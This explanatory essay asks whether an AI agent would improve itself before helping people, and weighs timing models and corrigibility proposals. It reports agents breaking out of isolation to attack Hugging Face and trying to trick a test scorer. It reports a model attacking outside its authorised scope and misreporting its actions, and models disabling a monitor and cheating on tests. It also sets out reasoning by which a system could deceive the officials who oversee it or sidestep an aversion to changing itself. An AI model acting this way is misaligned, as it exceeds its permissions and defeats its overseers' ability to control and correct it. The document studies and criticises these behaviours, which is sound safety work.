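The largest known case of agents seeking capabilities without permission occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated virtual computers. Many found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

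Some of the test tasks had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But among agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

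METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint investigation, that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR warns that these AI readers are often unreliable.

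Parts of the incident look a lot like improving first. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might help the whole group. Others deliberately risked failing their own task to find something out for the rest. Many kept working for days after finding an answer that would have passed, because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. In terms of the timing calculation, they kept preparing when the return on preparation was zero.

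But the incident fails the first test, because nobody outside the evaluation was waiting for the agents' answers. It mostly fails the second too, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between doing it now and doing it better later. The agents were also trying to make cheating look legitimate, not to get better at the task.

The incident is much stronger evidence about whether agents will act without permission. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and because they tended to help one another. An AI working on disease that reasoned this way might take over a university's computers whether it planned to treat patients this year or in ten years.

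The agents were also more likely to behave this way because they lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions that normally surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Even in the original incident, some agents read the message board and refused to take part.

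### Persistence and permission

Later reports also describe agents that go too far in pursuing their assigned task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated attacks on computer systems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra continued even though its instructions put anything not on the target list off limits. However, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

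In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also less accurate than its predecessor in telling users what it had done.

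According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, but it could carry on without asking permission and use outside services even when this was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance finishing tasks and acting safely. Azarm and colleagues saw the reverse tradeoff in Grok 4 Fast, which gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never cheated, but completed at most 43% of its tasks.

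The agents in these reports tried to finish the job immediately and ignored limits that got in the way, which is almost the opposite of postponing it. Judging by what agents have done so far, a present-day agent running the disease programme would be more likely to fail by treating patients with drugs it had no authority to use than by sending them home while it spent years studying.

### Agents with a good cause

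The AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, comes closer to the question because it has given agents openly benevolent goals. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes its first experiment, in which four agents had to raise as much money for charity as they could. They began with research, searching the web, writing documents and comparing charities in a spreadsheet, before they chose Helen Keller International and set up a donations page. After about a week, they had raised $300.

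In October 2025, the agents received the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". According to a summary by AI Digest (2025), they again went straight into research, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a joint research phase. AI Digest's timeline shows that they then spent three days building a tool connected with poverty benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summary and the timeline, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

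In both cases, the agents delayed their help a little to learn first, though nobody told them to. But some of the research was part of the job, since an agent can't raise money for a charity before choosing one. There was also no comparison group that started immediately, so we can't tell how much help the research delayed or whether it was worth the time. The agents initially had one week for the poverty goal, which gave them little reason to prepare for long.

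A later fundraiser suggests that waiting for more capability can be a mistake. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky) reports that a much more capable group of agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Fewer people followed the second attempt, and they could no longer join the agents' chat to help. If the first group had left the work to its successors, the charity might have received only about a quarter as much. The results show that public interest can matter more than capability, and the agents could not save that interest for later. They don't show that greater capability was harmful, because each group made only one attempt and the conditions differed.

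### How the results measure up

| Result | Benign goal | Real choice | Postponed help | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 questions | No | No | No | No, the questions raised the subject |
| InstrumentalEval, used by Alparslan and colleagues | In about half the scenarios | No, only written replies | No | Partly |
| Survival simulation | No | No | No | Partly |
| Chess and shutdown tests | No | No | No | Partly |
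| System maintenance, Azarm and colleagues | Yes, useful work | Weak, as the tasks were short | No | Yes |
| Mining during training | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | No | Rarely, as many tasks were impossible | The agents' own tasks, but no help to people | Yes |
| UK tests of GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
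| AI Village | Yes | Partly | Perhaps briefly, for research | Yes |

None of these results passes all four tests, so they don't establish whether a current AI agent with a benign goal would improve itself before helping people.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test the question with a simulated advice line. In each round, a hundred people ask for help, and anyone who gets no answer gives up. At first, the agent can answer ten people per round. It can also spend a round improving its own software, which raises that number by 15% but leaves everyone in that round without help. In the prompt, the researchers would ask the agent to help as many people as possible and tell it these facts and the number of rounds, without recommending whether to improve or help first.

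The best plan depends on the length of the programme. Over six rounds, an agent that answers from the start helps 60 people, while one that spends the first round improving itself helps an average of 57.5. Over twenty rounds, answering from the start helps 200 people, while improving for 13 rounds and then answering for seven helps about 430.

Running both versions would show whether an agent calculates or acts from habit. An agent that improves itself first only in the long version is probably weighing the results. If it also improves first in the short version, it favours capability even when that leaves people worse off. An agent that starts answering at once in both versions may not be looking ahead, or it may care especially about the people already waiting.

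A third version would keep the numbers the same but replace the people with files to sort. If agents improved themselves first just as often, the presence of people would seem not to affect their choice. In a fourth, the agent would need a supervisor's permission to change its software, and the supervisor would sometimes refuse. Researchers could count how often the agent asked and how often it went ahead after a refusal. They should also tell some agents to improve first, to check that the agents can use the upgrade and that the measurements detect when they do.

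Researchers would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 15% rate at the conventional 5% significance level. They should also vary the wording, given how much two short endings changed the Qwen3 model's behavior.

The main weakness of the simulation is that no real person is waiting for help. GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called its situation a game, so an agent that suspects a test may not behave as it would with real people. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a real queue where a few hours' delay would do little harm, such as questions from users of a free program.

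## What waiting costs people, and who should decide

People who get no answer from a simulated advice line lose very little, but patients who have to wait for a better medical system may die before it is ready. A plan can therefore save the most people overall and still wrong those harmed by the wait.

### A plan that saves the most people

Suppose a system can save one million lives a year now. Its capability doubles every year if it puts all its effort into improvement, but it can never save more than 60 million people a year, roughly the number who die worldwide. The programme lasts ten years.

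If the system helps at once and never improves, it saves 10 million people. If it improves first, it reaches the ceiling after 5.9 years and then saves about 246 million. While it improves, 5.9 million people die whom immediate help would have saved.

As a compromise, the system could put a tenth of its effort into helping until it reaches the ceiling. It would get there after 6.6 years and save about 216 million people in all.

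| Plan | Saved in the first 5.9 years (millions, rounded) | Saved after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once, never improve | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Improve for 5.9 years, then help | 0 | 246 | 246 |
| A tenth of effort on helping until the ceiling | 6 | 209 | 216 |

The compromise saves slightly more people in the first 5.9 years than immediate help does, because a tenth of a very capable system's effort achieves more than all of the original system's. But in the first year it saves only about 140,000 people, compared with a million under immediate help, and it takes 3.7 years to reach a rate of a million a year. Compared with improving first, it saves 6 million more people early on but 36 million fewer later.

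### Counting every life equally

Someone who gives every life the same weight, no matter when it is at risk, will choose to improve first. If they also count people not yet born, a few years of waiting will matter even less to them.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* examines this kind of impartial concern. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites it as showing that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The earlier paper's subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, suggests an argument for speed, since each year of delay is a year without the good lives that better technology would allow. But if a good future would last a billion years, one percentage point more chance of reaching it is worth about ten million years of delay.

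This argument supports waiting to improve safety, not capability. It would not justify an AI improving itself quickly at some risk of losing its goal. The argument also gives almost no weight to people alive today, because their lives are a tiny part of a billion years. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to consider views that give present people a stronger claim.

### The interests of people alive now

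Bostrom's 2026 working paper is about people's decision to build and launch a superintelligence, and it counts only people who already exist. A machine deciding whether to wait before helping would face a similar tradeoff. Waiting makes the eventual help safer, but about 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everybody. Launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

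These limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, the delay that maximises life expectancy is (1/s) × ln(p(m + s)/(m − n)) years. Here p is the initial risk, s is the rate at which research reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, launching now maximises life expectancy.

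The table gives *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*'s results when research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
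| The same, with extra years of life worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster research can justify a longer wait. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year. But if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is now, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety.

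Discounting made the system start helping sooner in the disease programme, where the loss from waiting came before the gain. But it favours delaying a launch, because the danger comes immediately and most of the extra years of life come much later. This effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, since waiting also postpones that improvement.

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once the finished system is available to study. Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly until they have such a system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

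Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die of all causes during the ten-year delay. But Bostrom's basic model also gives a delay of nearly ten years if the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Much of the disagreement about speed could therefore be about how large the risk is and how quickly research reduces it.

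The model's more basic weakness is that it only adds up years of life. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill nine people in ten and give the rest 1,400 years each would average 140 years per person, so by the simplest model it would be better than the present average of 40. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a launch, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

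### Who can afford to wait

The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. Under Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with 60 years left to live would serve their own interests best by waiting nearly 13 years, while someone with ten years left would do best to wait about four months.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off therefore favours less delay. This would change if years beyond about seventy added little to a life, because the old would then gain little from an early launch that put much of young people's lives at risk. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because a successful launch could restore old people's health.

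In the ten-year example, priority for the worst off is a good reason to treat some patients early, but not to skip improvement altogether. The compromise becomes better than improving first if saving someone in the first 5.9 years counts for at least 5.8 times as much as saving someone later. Immediate help without any improvement needs a factor of about 41, which is hard to justify because the people who would die in the eighth year are mostly alive today too, and many are no older or better off than those who will die this year.

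People can also misjudge what others want when deciding for them. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people deciding for them consistently underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. A health authority that assumed its oldest patients wouldn't mind waiting could make the same mistake.

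### What the people who wait could agree to

If nobody knew when they would fall ill, almost everyone would have a reason to want the AI to improve itself first. If eight billion people all faced the same risk, that plan would save about one in 33 of them over ten years, while helping immediately would save one in 800. One could argue that the patients who die early have no complaint, since they would have accepted the plan beforehand.

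But many people do know. A woman whose doctors give her two years to live gains nothing from a system that will start treating patients in six years. She would have agreed to wait if she hadn't known her prognosis, but that isn't the same as actually agreeing, and it is unlikely to persuade her now.

But requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, because a single patient could then block a plan that would save 236 million more people than immediate help. Those people have not agreed to die for her sake either. Respecting consent must therefore mean something weaker, such as leaving the decision to an authority that answers to the people affected and has heard from those who would lose most.

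It also matters whether patients already depend on the system. If it has never treated anyone, those who die while it improves are no worse off than if nobody had built it. If it has treated people for two years and their local clinics have closed because of it, stopping to improve itself would take away help they depend on. These patients would have a stronger complaint than the first group even if the same number died, and that difference wouldn't show up in a count of lives saved.

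In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter made a related objection to the surgery comparison, arguing that the analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and treats the operation as a utilitarian planner's decision. Existing people also care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's future. Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision" and that the analysis can inform that choice.

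That is a good answer for one patient, but the comparison is less helpful for millions. A heart patient who waits for a better surgeon risks only his own life, while a system that puts off treating people until it is a better doctor risks the lives of others who may have wanted treatment today.

### Giving now or giving later

Philanthropists face much the same choice. They can give money away now, or invest it and give more later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) analyses how a giver should divide spending between present and future projects, especially when other funders of the same cause are less patient.

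The argument for waiting relies partly on other people's impatience, which is measured by the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP). *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year, and two points of that compensate investors for their impatience. The cost of doing a given amount of good then rises by only 5% a year, so a perfectly patient giver can do about 2% more good by waiting a year.

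*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. At a 7% annual return, $10 billion becomes $8.68 trillion in a century, whether a foundation or poor people own it. If the recipients would rather spend it on food and medicine, that probably does them more good. Bouchard also asks whether the world's poorest people would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years on their behalf.

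Trammell answered in the discussion that givers should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being "more patient than they prefer". He thinks people discount their own future and don't care enough about later generations, so their preferences are not a reliable guide. Another commenter pointed out that Bouchard's argument is weaker if the people cheapest to help will live three generations from now, because they can't express a preference today.

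Bouchard's first option, handing people the money, has no exact equivalent for an AI system, because patients can't invest a treatment and collect a better one later. The nearest equivalent would be to let people decide how the system uses its time. They could still choose to have it improve itself first, as a poor family might choose to save.

Trammell's claim that giving later is probably better covers only the period before patient givers control a large share of the total funding for the people they want to help. A small foundation can save its money while other donors pay for this year's medicines. Similarly, one AI system among many could reasonably spend years on research if doctors and other systems kept treating patients. A system that provided most of a country's medical care would have a much weaker case for doing so.

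### Why a patient agent waits too long for most people

An AI system that doesn't discount future benefits will usually want to wait longer than the people it serves, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Many people are impatient, but even a perfectly patient person has a reason to prefer earlier help. Someone with an average of 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, which works like a 2.5% discount rate on benefits to that person alone. A system that counts benefits to anyone, including people born later, doesn't need any particular person to survive.

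The disease system whose growth rate halves each year should start helping after 3.8 years at a discount rate of 5%, as before, but only after 6.1 years at 1%. At the lower rate, it leaves patients untreated for another 2.3 years to become 6% more capable. It could have saved about 5,900 people in that time. Once it starts, the extra capability saves 150 more people a year, so it takes 39 years to make up the loss.

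That is about as long as the average person has left to live. Many of the people who lose from the extra wait are alive now, while much of the eventual gain goes to people not yet born. With no discounting, the system would have no reason to stop waiting. *The philanthropist's paradox* describes the same problem for donors, who may end up committed to investing forever.

People can also postpone too long. Bostrom describes how this could happen if those in charge of launching an AI were always too young and healthy to need it soon. Each group could have good reasons to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons would have replaced it. So neither a patient AI nor people who don't need its help soon are good judges of how long others should wait.

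### The problem of checking promised benefits

Waiting harms some people before anyone can see its benefit. After three years of improvement, the system in the ten-year example should be eight times as capable as it was at the start. Its developers could test that, but the system would not yet have saved anyone, and the 246 million lives would still depend on what happens next.

Overestimating growth made the disease programme worse than immediate treatment, but it might do less damage here. If capability grew by only 20% a year, a system that stuck to the original schedule would save about 12 million people, still more than by helping immediately. At 10%, it would save about 7 million, 3 million fewer than if it had helped from the start.

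The promised ceiling is harder to check than the growth rate, because it also depends on how long clinical trials and distribution take. If trials and distribution took three years after the system finished improving, and the system saved nobody during that time, the total saved would fall from 246 million to about 66 million. If they took four years, the total would be under 6 million, less than immediate help would save.

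Bouchard raises the same difficulty about philanthropy, where the case for waiting depends on numbers such as how well a foundation will work a century from now. People who can't find out such a number tend to rely on intuition, but in a forecasting exercise Bouchard cites, a small change to the wording of a question changed the answers by a factor of 750,000. To show how much depends on such assumptions, Bouchard compares saving lives now at up to $5,500 each with saving them in a hundred years at $7.5 million each. Spending $10 billion now saves at least 1.8 million people, while investing it for a century and spending the resulting $8.68 trillion saves fewer than 1.2 million. But this comparison also relies on a guess that the poorest countries will by then be as rich as the United States is today.

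An AI system might forecast much better than people do, but that wouldn't make its forecasts easier to check. If it predicted a medical breakthrough using science that no human understood, the authority might not be able to tell a confident mistake from a correct forecast, and would have to trust the system's judgement about whether the system should keep improving.

Very large promises make this worse. If the ten-year plan either works as promised or saves nobody, it has a higher expected value than immediate help once its chance of success is above about 4%. If the system promised to save ten times as many lives, a chance above about 0.4% would be enough. An authority that followed this reasoning could approve almost any delay if the forecast was big enough and nobody could rule it out.

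### Should the system decide?

The best argument for letting the system choose the timing is that human mistakes about it could kill millions of people. If the forecast in the ten-year example is right and the authority insists on a year of treatment before it allows improvement, 59 million fewer people are saved. Even delaying improvement by a month for debate would mean about 5 million more deaths. The system may also be less biased than voters, who can favour themselves. The people who would be saved in the eighth year don't yet know who they are, and people not yet born can't vote. A system that gave everyone equal weight could protect people whose interests voters overlook.

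This is a serious argument, and sometimes a system that overruled people would save more lives. But it depends on the system's forecast being right and its goal being intact, and the authority can't confirm either. A system that had misjudged its growth rate could make the same argument.

The system's expertise covers only part of the decision. It may know better than anyone how quickly it can improve and how many people it could save. But the choice between improving first and the compromise depends on whether saving one person this year should count for as much as saving six people seven years from now, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that. If the system settles the question alone, it imposes whatever priorities its designers or its training happened to give it.

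Bouchard sees a similar problem with foundations that save for a century, because they accumulate power along with money. Bouchard writes, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, that most Western democracies prohibit them. A self-improving system would likewise become more powerful during the years it helped nobody, which would make it harder to overrule if the promised benefits didn't arrive.

People can consider the system's advice and still make the decision themselves. The system can present its forecast, explain what would show the forecast to be wrong, and recommend years of improvement. The authority can let it start improving while the debate continues, which avoids most of the delay that deliberating would cause. If the system's shorter-term forecasts keep proving correct, people may reasonably give it more say over the timing, as long as they can reverse that choice.

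## Designing systems that leave the timing to people

People can keep the final say over when a system improves itself only if it asks before it starts and stops when they tell it to. A system that calculates it would do more good by improving first has a reason to do neither. In the ten-year disease programme with g = 0.2 and no learning on the job, it saves about 13,600 people if it first improves itself for five years, and 10,000 if it obeys an order to treat patients throughout. Researchers have proposed several ways to change that calculation or to stop a system from acting on it.

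### Small tasks and short horizons

The simplest remedy is to shorten the system's time horizon. Improving first doesn't save more lives in a programme shorter than 1/g years, which is five years when g is 0.2. A system that counts only the lives it saves in the next four years will therefore treat patients from the first day. It will keep treating them even if the authority renews the programme every year, because the time left never exceeds five years.

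The safe horizon shrinks as growth speeds up. If capability doubled every month, the threshold would be about six weeks, and a system with a four-year horizon would leave patients waiting for nearly all of that time. So people would have to set the horizon using a growth rate that nobody knows well.

A short horizon also rules out useful work. A vaccine that takes three years to develop is worth nothing to a system that counts only this year's lives, even if it would save a million people in the fourth year. People could divide the work into one-year stages and reward the system for completing each one. They could assign retraining in the same way, so that the system improves when they ask it to. But they would need to know which stages lead to a vaccine, and a system that cares only about this year's stage has no reason to warn them that next year's will fail.

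Satisficing limits how much the system has to achieve instead of how long it has. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose the authority asks for at least a 95% chance of saving 900 people this year. The system could treat patients itself, with a 96% chance of success, or build a far more powerful assistant to do the job, with a 99.9% chance. Both plans pass, and the rule neither favours the first nor requires the assistant to be a satisficer. Telling the system to choose the plan that takes the least effort may not help, because delegating to a powerful assistant could take less effort than treating patients itself.

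### An aversion to changing itself

Designers could instead make a system averse to self-modification. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined a system that feels "nauseous" at the thought of changing its source code. He argued that the aversion would become one more problem for the system to solve, and that it could get the same benefit through the proxy agents or the extra layer of software described earlier. He expected barriers in the operating system to fail for the same reason. He thought it better to accept that these systems will improve themselves and to make sure they behave well when they do.

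In the ten-year programme where a year of retraining makes the system 20% more effective, it saves 10,800 people if it retrains and 10,000 if it doesn't. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 lives from the score of any plan that changes the system's own code. Retraining now scores 9,800, so the system rejects it. But if it can build a separate machine with the same improved abilities in thirteen months, that plan saves 10,700 people and loses no points. The penalty has then made the patients wait a month longer than retraining would have, and left them with a machine that may have no penalty for changing its own code.

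Omohundro's objection works because the system still values becoming more capable and is averse to only one way of doing it. He gave no proof that every restriction must fail, and a system that learned in training to ask before changing itself might also ask before building another system to assist it. A broader aversion to becoming more capable by any route would be harder to get around, but it would need a definition of "more capable" that doesn't stop an AI that helps a doctor from reading a test result.

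### Penalties for gaining power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose such a definition. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve goals other than its own. The designer supplies the main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the system could expect on that goal if it took action a in situation s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The system then maximises a reduced reward:

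R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

The fraction is the total change in what the system could achieve, relative to what it could achieve by doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count against an action as much as losses do. A penalty on losses alone would never discourage a system from hiding from its operators to avoid being switched off, because staying on preserves its ability to pursue almost every goal. This is why gains count too, even though nobody minds a system becoming better at the right goal.

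Suppose each plan for the disease programme counts as a single action and 10,000 lives score 1. Treating patients scores 1 and, we assume, leaves the system's other abilities unchanged. A year of retraining scores 1.08 before the penalty, but raises what the system could achieve on every auxiliary goal by half. At λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty is about 0.34, which lowers retraining's score to about 0.75, so the system treats patients. It would choose retraining only if λ were below 0.16.

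The penalty works less well when the system can improve itself quickly. If a nearly instant upgrade multiplied both the lives the system could save and its score on every auxiliary goal by ten, the upgrade would score 10 − 9λ. At λ = 0.67 that is about 4, so the system would upgrade. Only a λ above 1 would stop it. In the experiments, however, an agent with a λ above 1 never completed its task if reaching the goal ended the run, because finishing would have left it unable to pursue anything else.

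Those experiments used small grid worlds and randomly generated auxiliary goals. In a world where the obvious path pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, five random goals were enough to make the agent go around it. An agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests, including one in which it had to leave its off-switch alone. A simpler version disabled the switch because it compared doing so immediately with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it, so the gain seemed to be 1 unit instead of 250. The same kind of comparison could fail to prevent self-improvement, since renting one processor this week changes little compared with renting it next week.

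The choice of comparison can also create strange incentives. Turner and colleagues found that if the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. An equivalent medical system would cure a patient and then bring back the disease. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem.

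The formula also doesn't distinguish between sanctioned and unsanctioned improvement. An authority that wanted six months of research would have to lower λ or exempt the research from the penalty, and either change would need its own safeguards.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

A system may have a reason to ask permission if it thinks people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple assistance game in which a robot has three options. It can carry out its plan without asking, which is worth U to the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise value for the person but doesn't know U.

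Suppose the disease system's plan is to improve itself before treating anyone. The plan is worth 100 if the system is right about people's priorities, and −80 if people care much more about this year's patients than it thinks. The table gives the expected value of each choice, depending on how confident the system is that the plan is good.

| Confidence | Improve without asking | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs one time in ten |
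|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 | 60 | 50.8 |
| 90% | 82 | 90 | 80.2 |
| 99% | 98.2 | 99 | 89.0 |

At 60% confidence, asking a person is clearly better, because the person will block the plan exactly when it would do harm. If the person never errs, asking remains better at any confidence short of certainty, though the advantage shrinks from 32 to 0.8 as confidence rises. If the person errs one time in ten, the system should stop asking once it is more than 88% confident. At one error in a hundred, that limit rises to almost 99%.

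Asking also takes time, which the game leaves out. At 90% confidence, even an answer from someone who is always right adds only 8 to the expected value, so the system would go ahead alone if the delay lowered the expected value by more than 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of asking over the best alternative when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage is σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the plan's real value and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. It disappears if the person's answers have nothing to do with U, because the robot then learns nothing about U from being switched off.

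Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. The worry is that a very capable system might come to see health officials as it would see the toddler. Designers also can't simply make the machine extremely unsure. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants will ask about everything and achieve less, and that this loss grows with the number of options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off-switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

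Giving the person more information doesn't always help either. It can make the machine less willing to wait in a version of the game where each side sees only part of the situation, according to Nayebi (2025) in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

A more serious gap is that in the original game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the disease system is 60% confident and could study patients' records and letters until it was right 99 times in 100. Deciding alone after that study would be worth about 59, compared with 50.8 for asking the person who errs one time in ten.

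Studying what people want before helping them is itself a way of improving first. A system that spends a year learning patients' preferences before treating any of them has delayed its help to become more capable, even if it does so out of respect for their wishes. The study also makes the system more confident, and so less likely to ask. Learning people's preferences while treating them shortens the wait, but it also reduces the system's uncertainty.

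### Stopping when told and asking before starting

Once the system is confident, its benign goal does little to protect people's authority. *The Veto Variable* argues that a goal of promoting welfare would keep a system from destroying the people it serves, but not from quietly managing the few who can overrule it. Suppose twenty officials can stop the disease system. Even if it counted deceiving an official as badly as letting that official die, deceiving all of them would count as 20 deaths, while improving first would save 3,600 more people. This calculation changes if the system expects the officials to catch its mistakes, because it then has its own reason to keep them well informed.

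Corrigibility is supposed to hold even when the system is sure that it is right. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term to AI research in 2015, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists their criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, which matters most for a system that rewrites or replaces itself. None of these criteria requires the agent to ask before it starts improving itself.

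A goal that meets the criteria is surprisingly hard to write down. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If the designers forbid it to refuse, it detours to press a button that blocks such requests. If they reward it for accepting, it goes out of its way to be shut down.

Hudson's solution has three steps. First, the designers let the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it never benefits from sabotaging the channel through which updates arrive. Second, they score each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse them. Third, they add a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent receives its score when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and tries to maximize only the score for its present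 choice, so it has nothing to gain from protecting its goal for later.

The next table applies this to the disease system, using invented figures and a bonus of 1. A plan that accepts updates is worth less under the original goal because people might interrupt the plan.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients throughout, accept updates | 9,000 | 10,001 |
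| Improve for five years, refuse updates | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| Improve for five years, accept updates | 9,500 | 13,601 |
| Block updates, then improve first | 13,300 | 13,301 at most |

As Hudson promises, the best plan after the transformation no longer involves refusing or blocking updates, but it still begins with five years of improvement. The system would start without asking and stop as soon as somebody told it to. By then, some patients would already have gone without treatment. Hudson acknowledges that, in general, an agent can do significant damage before anyone asks it to change.

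An experiment with three language models shows the same split. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they had information that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they also had information on how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described Hudson's transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of runs, so they resisted correction far less but were no better at doing the task as people intended.

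A related proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley would have an agent compare only futures of the same length, so that it never gains by prolonging its own operation. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility. The proposal also wouldn't settle whether the agent improves itself before helping people, because an agent comparing only ten-year futures can still prefer those in which it improves first.

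### Requiring approval

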